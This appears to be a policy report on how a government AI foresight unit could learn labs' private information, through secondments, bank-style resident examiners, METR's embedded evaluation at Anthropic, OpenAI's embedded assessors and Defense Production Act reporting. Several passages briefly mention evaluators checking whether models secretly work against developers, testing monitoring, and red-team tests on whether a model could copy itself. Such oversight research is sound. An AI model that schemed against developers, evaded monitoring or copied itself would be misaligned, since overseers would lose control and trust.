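Britain's Industry 100 scheme lends company staff to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for between one day a week and one day a month. The Chancellor launched it, and early vacancies covered the security of internet-connected devices and web applications, according to UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill*. NCSC reports that the scheme had 160 secondees by October 2025, 43 of whom had joined that year. They would provide as much work as 32 full-time staff if each worked one day a week, or about eight if each worked one day a month.

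Recent secondees have studied threats to aviation, including to satellite navigation, and helped develop a service for sharing data on attacks. Others bring expertise in AI, biometrics and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Energy has overtaken finance as the best-represented of the country's critical infrastructure sectors.

Secondees must pass a Security Check, the British clearance for regular access to secret material. Their employers continue to pay their salaries, which NCSC describes as a way "to maintain independence". That keeps secondees independent of the government, but it doesn't make their advice independent of their employers. NCSC's public description contains no rules on conflicts of interest. Vetting officials can attach restrictions to a clearance to deal with a conflict in individual cases.

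The only published evaluation is a survey in which host teams rated over 80% of their secondees as "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable". A high score is unsurprising because hosts choose their own secondees and do not pay for them. The survey also doesn't show whether the secondees told NCSC anything it could not have learned otherwise.

### Legal cover for these contacts in the United States

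American officials who want regular private talks with a group of companies face several legal problems. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that give the government collective advice to meet in public and open their records. Rival companies that exchange sensitive information risk breaching competition law. Freedom-of-information requests could expose what companies hand over, and a regulator could use that information against them.

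From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework of councils, let companies in industries such as power, water and telecommunications discuss threats with officials in private, because its meetings were exempt from the advisory-committee rules.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and exempts them from competition law when they share signs of a cyberattack or ways to defend against one. The information is also exempt from public disclosure (Mayer Brown, 2025), and federal, state and local regulators may not use it in enforcement (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Sharing under the act is voluntary, although Congress passed a separate law in 2022 to make companies in critical industries report serious cyber incidents.

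Both protections then became unreliable. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abolished several advisory bodies, including CIPAC, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). It also ended the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose members had included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, in which government and company analysts studied subjects together. Of the three, the exchange program was the closest to what a foresight unit needs.

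The Secretary of Homeland Security called the bodies "unnecessary". Industry witnesses told Congress that the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) was vital, according to CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel*. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported doubts about whether companies could still trust the administration with sensitive relationships. These doubts affected what companies shared. Industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

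DHS announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, more than a year later. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, the Secretary exempted it from the advisory-committee law. But it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and DHS must renew it every two years. A software trade group welcomed it, while security officers in the health and water industries warned that companies would hold back without legal protection.

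The 2015 act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and on 3 February the President signed a retroactive extension to 30 September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. After another short renewal, it is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups have asked for ten more years. The House included a ten-year extension in its defence bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul will not support a long renewal without limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

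Even with a long renewal, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would do little for AI forecasting. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. A lab could use it to share a flaw its model had found in someone's software, but probably not the model's training compute or the date of the next training run. A secondee working alone would not normally count as an advisory committee, but a regular panel of staff from several labs could. The panel's members would also need competition lawyers to settle what they could say in front of each other.

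### Schemes that bring AI staff into government

In 2023, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) started Expert Exchange, which brought people from companies and universities into the department to share their knowledge and learn how the civil service works, according to Tech Monitor. The trade association techUK says the later DSIT Fellowship offered 25 part-time secondments of 12 months. Government Transformation's *Government seeks top tech talent to drive AI reform* reports that the fellowship sought mid-career and senior specialists in AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and other fields to work in central government teams. A foresight team could use such a scheme without a new law, but 25 places spread over so many fields may not bring in anyone from a frontier lab.

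The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, is much larger. It aims to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that about 30 companies, including Google Public Sector, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to support the program, for example by training recruits or nominating experienced managers to lead teams. Hiring has been slow. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that agencies had only about 60 recruits at work by June 2026 and about 500 by mid-November, half the target for the first group.

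Most of the projects listed for Tech Force involve modernising the government's own computer systems. The Institute for Law & AI suggests adding projects to evaluate AI models, partly because the work would attract good applicants. Without such projects, a foresight unit would find few Tech Force recruits who knew how labs train frontier models.

Other American arrangements require much less time. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI. They were to serve about 120 hours a year while keeping their civilian work. Executives know their company's plans better than a young engineer does, but Palantir also sells software to the Army, so the conflict of interest is sharper. In 2021 the National Security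 Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, proposed a civilian reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year.

The most experienced insiders have joined government by changing jobs rather than on secondment. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, worked at OpenAI. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became head of AI safety at the US institute that later became CAISI. People also move the other way, as Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025. A former employee owes the company less loyalty than a secondee does, but is still bound by its confidentiality agreement and no longer sees its new results.

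### Pay, shares and recusal

Tech Force salaries were expected to range from $150,000 to $200,000 (Fortune, 2025), far less than a senior lab researcher earns. The larger difficulty is that technology companies pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that employees receive in instalments if they stay. A recruit who had to give up the remaining instalments might refuse to come.

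Section 209 of the federal criminal code makes it an offence for an outside employer to pay someone for government work. In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* that recruits on unpaid leave could generally keep receiving stock awarded before they joined the government. Whether they can depends on whether there is a direct, intentional link between the stock and the government job. In the case the office considered, a company had awarded the stock long before the recruit discussed joining, and would have delivered it to anyone on leave.

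Suppose an engineer is due to receive $600,000 of company stock in 12 equal quarterly instalments. During a year in government, the engineer would receive $200,000 of it, as much as the highest Tech Force salary, and would therefore have a strong interest in the company's success.

A separate law, section 208, covers that interest by barring officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. For years, ethics regulations have exempted officials from the ban on matters involving a listed company if they hold no more than $15,000 of its shares, but a single instalment in this example is more than three times that amount. The Justice Department's lawyers assumed that recruits would stay out of any matter affecting their employer.

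The reasoning may not apply to the people a foresight unit would most want. The lawyers assumed that secondees would be mid-grade staff on technical projects with no say over policy, and they did not consider executives or employees of start-ups. A lab researcher advising ministers on the future of AI would have more influence over policy. But a scenario for 2030 rarely affects one company's finances directly, so section 208 might restrict forecasting less than work such as buying software.

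An American agency could not put secondees on its regular staff while their companies paid them, as in Industry 100, because section 209 would forbid the company salary. The telephone companies' representatives at the National Coordinating Center remained company employees.

### What a secondee is free to pass on

Labs' confidentiality agreements vary, but they normally cover unpublished results and plans, and they still apply during leave. It is harder to forbid staff from using their general skill and judgement. The table applies this distinction to the five kinds of private information that matter most to a forecaster.

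| Subject | What a secondee can usually offer | What the lab would have to authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Which public tests insiders trust, and why | Test scores |
| Training compute | Whether a method of estimating it is sound | The figure |
| Reinforcement learning | Which skills are hard to train, in general terms | Results of the lab's experiments |
| AI's share of research | What still slows researchers down once AI writes the code | The measured gain in speed |
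| Plans | How labs decide whether to release a model | Dates, chip orders and the size of the next run |

A secondee can easily disclose confidential information by accident. If an official shows a secondee an outside estimate of a model's training compute and asks whether it is too high, even a refusal to answer may be a clue. It is safer to ask what could make such an estimate wrong. For example, Hobbs and colleagues tried to infer GPT-5's compute from its price. An engineer who had worked on pricing could have explained the method's weakness without giving any figures.

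A secondee may be most valuable for knowing what to ask, which helps officials put better questions to the labs. A secondee can also name the person inside a lab who knows the answer. During the Melissa and "I Love You" computer virus outbreaks, American officials turned to members of the company exchange in this way to confirm what was happening.

A lab could let its secondee share more under a written agreement, like the coordinating center's, that states which facts the secondee may share and with whom. The three levels of sharing used in the security exchanges would suit forecasting well. Lab results could stay among the people making the estimates, colleagues in other departments could see the estimators' reasoning, and only the finished scenario would be public. The secondee would in effect be giving a confidential briefing whose contents the lab chose.

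### The risk of capture

In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington objected to Tech Force recruits who "may still be beholden to an outside employer". Recruits with no company to return to also face pressure to favour the partner companies, because those companies have promised to consider them for jobs afterwards.

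The case for the scheme is that the government would otherwise lack the expertise. Kupor (2026), writing in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* as director of the agency that runs Tech Force, argues that federal employees are less than 2% of the American workforce and that needless barriers keep the rest out. A foresight unit without insiders still hears from the labs through their press releases and chief executives, but has nobody on staff to judge their claims.

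In 1991 the government wanted to avoid security risks whatever the cost. After years of meetings in the security exchanges, it better understood why companies preferred to balance risk against expense. The National Communications System counted this as a success, but an outsider could find it hard to tell whether officials had become better informed or had merely adopted the industry's view.

A secondee's forecasts could be biased even if they were sincere. Secondees would probably share the confidence about automating AI research that Field and colleagues found at frontier companies. The unit could take secondees from more than one lab and have them work alongside more sceptical academics. It could also ask each of them for dated predictions with probabilities and check these after six months to see whose judgement deserved weight. Norway's experience with oil forecasts suggests keeping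 such records even for experts who seem impartial.

### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

A Tech Force manager on two years' leave would finish the posting with knowledge of frontier AI that was several model generations old. Clearance also delays hiring, usually by two to six months.

A secondee's understanding of how labs work stays useful longer than their knowledge of any one model. Someone who has seen a large training run through to release will still know two years later which steps tend to cause delay and how much a model typically improves after its main training run. But lab practices can change. Labs have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, and a researcher who left before that shift would have a poor sense of how fast models now improve.

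Part-time secondees stay current because they keep working at their company between visits to government. This makes Industry 100's part-time model better for forecasting than a long leave, but it also means that the secondee always has recent confidential information. A lab may therefore be more willing to release an employee for a year than to trust one who visits a government office every week.

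The Institute for Law & AI also proposes sending officials to work at companies for one or two years. An official posted to a lab would see current work and could return knowing which questions the lab's staff could not yet answer. But the lab would ask the official to sign a confidentiality agreement before starting, and its terms would determine what the official could report to government.

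## Examiners resident in banks and evaluators resident in AI labs

US examiners who work inside the largest banks have a stronger position than an official posted to an AI lab would, because federal law gives them access to the banks' records and determines who may read their findings. Anthropic cited bank examiners as a model in October 2026, when it gave staff of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, access close to that of its own employees. OpenAI announced a more limited arrangement with four outside groups a month later. METR has since published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's internal models are improving, which forecasters need. But the evaluators work in the labs only because the labs allow it, and they have no duty to report to any government.

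### What a bank examiner can demand

Two federal agencies do most of the examining inside the largest US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. Examiners visit small banks every year or so, but each of the largest banks has a permanent team of examiners who read internal risk reports and question managers year-round. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

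The law lets OCC examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination faces up to five years in prison, and anyone who makes a false entry in a bank's books to deceive an examiner faces up to 30 years. A bank can give examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

Banks tolerate these powers because examiners must keep what they learn secret. This "confidential supervisory information" belongs to the agency, so a bank may not publish even its own rating without permission. Examiners who leak it can face prosecution. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman Sachs obtained confidential documents from an old colleague. Both men pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and regulators fined Goldman more than $80 million.

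Even with these powers, examiners can miss large problems. In early 2012 JPMorgan's traders built up a huge position in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts, and lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted figures on these trades from its reports to the OCC, whose examiners learned from the press how big the position was.

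### How stress tests use the confidential data

The Federal Reserve's stress test estimates how much capital each large bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's. The test has four steps:

1. Banks with at least $100 billion of assets file detailed confidential returns, including monthly data on individual mortgages and credit-card accounts.
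2. The Fed invents a recession and publishes the path of 28 economic and financial variables over nine quarters. In the 2025 test, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third.
3. Fed staff run their own models on each bank's data. For a loan, they multiply the chance of default by the amount owed and by the share the bank would lose. They also project the bank's income.
4. They add the income to the bank's starting capital, subtract the losses, and publish the lowest level that each bank reaches.

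Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $130 billion of capital, a ratio of 13%. During the recession, it earns $60 billion before losses of $85 billion. Ignoring taxes and dividends, its capital falls to $105 billion and its ratio to 10.5%, well above the 4.5% minimum. In the 2025 test, the combined ratio of the 22 banks fell from 13.4% to 11.6%.

From its stress tests, the Fed publishes a forward-looking figure for every bank without revealing any customer's loan. The figure estimates what would happen in a hypothetical recession, so the test is closer to a foresight unit's scenario than to a forecast. In an AI version, an agency could send every lab the same scenario, such as the shortage of computing power in GO-Science's Slow Burn. It would collect each lab's figures on training compute and past results, then estimate how far capabilities would still rise under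 that scenario.

The third step would be the weakest. The Fed has decades of data on how borrowers behave in recessions, whereas Costa found only seven AI systems with public figures for both compute and time horizon. An agency with confidential returns could build a better model, but its first estimates would be rough. It would also have to decide whether to publish the model. The Fed long kept many details of its models secret so that banks could not choose investments to suit the test. Banks sued over this in 2024, and in 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models. Labs would have less reason than banks to game an exercise that set no capital requirement.

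### Do examiners defer to the banks?

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff sought consensus and were reluctant to speak up. Many interviewees thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks. One recalled seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. The report was confidential until the commission that investigated the crisis released it.

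Carmen Segarra became a New York Fed examiner in 2011 and was stationed at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. Segarra had concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months, citing poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her finding about Goldman was correct.

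One recording concerns a deal that Segarra's superior considered legal but "shady". After officials questioned Goldman about it, a colleague worried that their questions might discourage the bank from volunteering such information in future. The Fed could legally demand the information, but its staff still treated disclosure as a favour.

The OCC and the New York Fed later moved some teams out of banks and into government offices. A panel of foreign supervisors had questioned the OCC's practice of basing examiners full-time at banks. Distance weakens personal ties, but it also reduces the chance conversations that are one of the main reasons for having residents.

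Statistical studies suggest that supervision still reduces risk-taking. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention from supervisors. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the New York Fed found that these banks had less risky loans than similar-sized banks that ranked lower in other districts, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. In 1983, a regulator of savings institutions moved an office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the supervisors left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions those supervisors had overseen then took more risks and failed more often.

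Neither study tests whether basing examiners inside the bank helps. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns examining, and found that the federal examiners were about twice as likely to lower a bank's rating. Two agencies with similar access can therefore reach different judgements, which is a reason to give forecasters the underlying figures as well as the examiner's opinion.

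### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

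Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto the researchers' reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

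These terms are looser than earlier ones. Under those earlier terms, Anthropic could veto METR's entire review of its August report, although it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

Most of METR's published work on labs concerns safety, specifically whether models misbehave and whether companies would notice. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI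 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data METR saw included compute for each kind of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. That covers most of the private information a forecaster would want.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

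The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration is an artefact. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

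Including internal models changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that from public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. That is hard to argue once the unreleased models are included. A widening gap between internal and public models leads people who see only the public ones into this error.

### What the finding is worth to a forecaster

Suppose that time horizons had been doubling every seven months, and that a faster pace on Anthropic's index shortens the doubling time in proportion. Nobody has established the second assumption, but it allows a rough estimate of how METR's range affects a forecast one year ahead.

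| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Doublings in a year | Growth of the time horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 1.3 times | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| 2 times | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 3 times | 5.1 | 35 times |

METR's finding rules out little at the upper end, but it makes the first row, which a unit would get by extending the old trend, look too low. METR published it a week after finishing its work, whereas EIA takes about two months to publish monthly oil production.

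The public cannot check most of the reasoning. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than the one it described in October. It redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. A forecaster who saw all the evidence would therefore still be uncertain.

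The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show what redaction can conceal. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean well below two.

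METR has been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic, more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

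### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models would secretly work against their developers, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
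- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and expects to test its monitoring again.
- Transluce will review the company's tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of them is assigned to measure how fast capabilities are improving. METR may learn something about this from the reinforcement learning run, but its stated subject is misbehaviour.

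Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff were to start in early December and stay six weeks. They can use at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about such models. They can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

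Assessors find it harder to publish what staff tell them. Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), cannot use information from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a junior employee's mistake, but it also excludes the informal judgement that a resident is well placed to hear. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for starting voluntarily but argues that the access falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that it might reach no firm conclusion.

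The terms still improve on those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes terms under which outside testers needed the company's written approval to publish and had to keep confidential anything they learned from an unreleased model. Those testers mostly saw models shortly before release, too late to give a forecaster much warning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is also too late for safety, because some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally.

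### Consent instead of law

The bank comparison fits the office arrangements better than the legal ones.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | Federal law | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| Penalty for misleading them | Prison | None specific | None specific |
| What they publish | Almost nothing on individual banks | Reports, with redactions | Reports, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
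| What government receives | Everything | Nothing by right | Nothing by right |

A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, lacked independence and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges pointed to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. The Segarra recordings make the worry about authority more serious, because if examiners with statutory powers feared losing a bank's goodwill, evaluators whose access depends on a lab's goodwill have more to fear.

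Unlike bank examiners, METR is protected by a right to publish. If Anthropic withheld something important or ended the arrangement, METR could say so publicly, which would damage the company's reputation. But this works only if METR notices the problem. The 65 examiners at JPMorgan did not see the trades that mattered, and only six people are watching Anthropic.

### The case for audits, and an objection

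*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that private auditors check labs' safety claims using deep access to non-public information. It argues that public disclosure alone is not enough because many details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. Financial auditors already solve a similar problem by reading a company's private books and publishing a conclusion that investors rely on.

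The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, which is not yet technically possible. Auditors would see how labs train models and divide up their computing power, and would interview staff. The company's board would get the full report, regulators would get it "in some cases", and the public would get a summary. Findings would expire once the assumptions behind them no longer held.

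Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do this sort of evaluation, so they have an interest in the market they propose. Their plan would also need an addition to serve forecasters, because it covers four kinds of risk (misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms) but not the pace of capabilities. An auditor could examine a lab's compute records thoroughly and publish nothing on how fast its models were improving.

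Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready for audits. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies do not yet make standard, verifiable claims and that there are no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks, so outsiders need to see the evidence and argue about it. Her objection is weaker for the pace of progress than for loss of control, because test scores and compute are numerical. Yet METR's own range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from different analyses of the same scores, and a foresight unit that received only the figure of 2 could not choose among those analyses.

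### Three ways a foresight unit could gain

The easiest option is to use what the evaluators publish. GO-Science's June scenarios predate METR's estimate, and a revised edition could use that estimate to judge whether the trend scenarios still have the right starting point. A unit could also ask METR and Anthropic, before the next assessment, for particular measurements, such as the length of the internal lead in months. That figure would help rivals less than a description of how the lab achieved the lead.

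A second possibility is for METR to give a few cleared officials a fuller summary, agreed with the lab. Anthropic redacted evidence to keep it from competitors, and a foresight unit does not build models, so the company might allow this if it trusted the officials not to leak the summary or pass it to a regulator. METR already works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, according to its website. But under the policy described by METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames. METR could not share a lab's figures with government through those partnerships without the lab's agreement.

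METR has already collected the same information from several labs. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and told it about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved what could become public, and METR then published one report on all of them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated. A government could ask for a confidential annex containing the trends, delivered on the same dates each year.

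The third way is to give evaluators a statutory role. One model is section 166 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which lets a regulator require a firm to commission a report from an outside expert whom the regulator appoints or approves. The firm pays for the report, and the regulator reads it. A similar law for AI would give evaluators legal backing while keeping them private and expert. Their contracts need not prevent this, since the confidentiality terms OpenAI published in 2025 already allow a recipient to make disclosures that the law requires, with efforts to keep them limited. Others would go further and put government testers in the labs.

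Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, which would be quicker than passing a statute. But a subpoena would produce only one set of documents. Other labs would also learn that Congress may obtain whatever they show a resident evaluator, and since labs decide how much evaluators see, they might share less for the next assessment. A statute that set in advance what evaluators could see, who could read it and how it could be used would avoid this problem, but would take years to pass.

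## US federal access to AI labs, from ordered reports to voluntary testing

METR sees Anthropic's records because Anthropic lets it, but for almost a year the US government did not depend on such permission. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report their plans for training large AI models. President Trump revoked the order behind those reports in January 2025, and his administration now relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing. The tests come later in development than the reports did, when models are nearly ready for sale rather than before they are built.

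### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from every company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model" (Section 4.2, Federal Register, 2023). The term meant a large general-purpose model that could do serious harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

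Each company had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief would need them to run the model. The company also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the results had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and whether a model could copy itself.

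The order required companies to report a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The owner of a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if the cluster sat in one data centre, had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it would take about five weeks.

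The order required Commerce to update these thresholds regularly, which it could do without a new law. It also required Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. These reports would have given officials a second record to compare with a developer's own account, though only for foreign customers.

### The survey and the quarterly rule

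On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that enforces export controls and surveys industries important to defence, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September the bureau proposed requiring regular reports. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot.

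Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), companies would send a notice on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The notice would list any training run above 10^26 operations, and any large cluster, that the company planned in the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete a faulty answer and seven to clarify one. After filing once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

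Several details of the rule would have helped a forecaster. Labs would have filed notices every three months covering the next six, so officials would normally have heard of a run three to six months before it began, provided the lab had planned that far ahead. The rule counted reinforcement learning as training, so labs could not have left out a stage that now produces much of their progress. The confirmations of no activity would have let officials spot missing returns.

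The bureau expected zero to 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated their combined paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work, which is little work for a company that can afford such a training run. The bureau planned to collect the answers under an approval that the White House budget office had already given for the bureau's industry surveys. This would have avoided the emergency procedure that caused the EIA's survey of cryptocurrency miners to fail.

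### Whether the law allowed it

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that industry could supply the armed forces. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the attorneys general of 20 states said the President could invoke it only for military purposes (Route Fifty, *States clash over what responsible AI looks like*, 2024). Utah's attorney general, who signed the letter, said the administration could not bypass Congress. At a U.S. House hearing, a member from South Carolina argued that the country was not at war and that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no "logical sunset". In *Chilson Testimony* (2024), Chilson called section 4.2 of the order a misuse of the Act but accepted that the President had authority for many of the order's other requests for information. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) said the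 rule would burden developers and endanger their trade secrets.

Commerce justified the reporting requirement by citing the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand reports, records and sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI models, so Commerce argued that it needed to know what models were coming and whether they were safe to rely on. Lawfare points out that Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers, not its much stronger power to compel production.

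This reply is convincing for a single survey, since the Act authorises studies of an industry. It is weaker for a permanent quarterly reporting requirement, because a study normally ends, which was the basis of the complaint about the lack of an end date. No court settled the matter. Based on the public comments, the Institute for Law & AI judged that a legal challenge was unlikely and that the reports would continue unless the next administration scrapped the rule.

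Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the reporting rule. The Defense Production Act still applies to AI, and Lawfare argues that Biden's use of it makes it harder for a lab to claim otherwise. A future president could therefore restart the reports within a few months. Because a later president could end them again in a day, a forecaster who wants a ten-year series of figures needs a statute that requires the reports.

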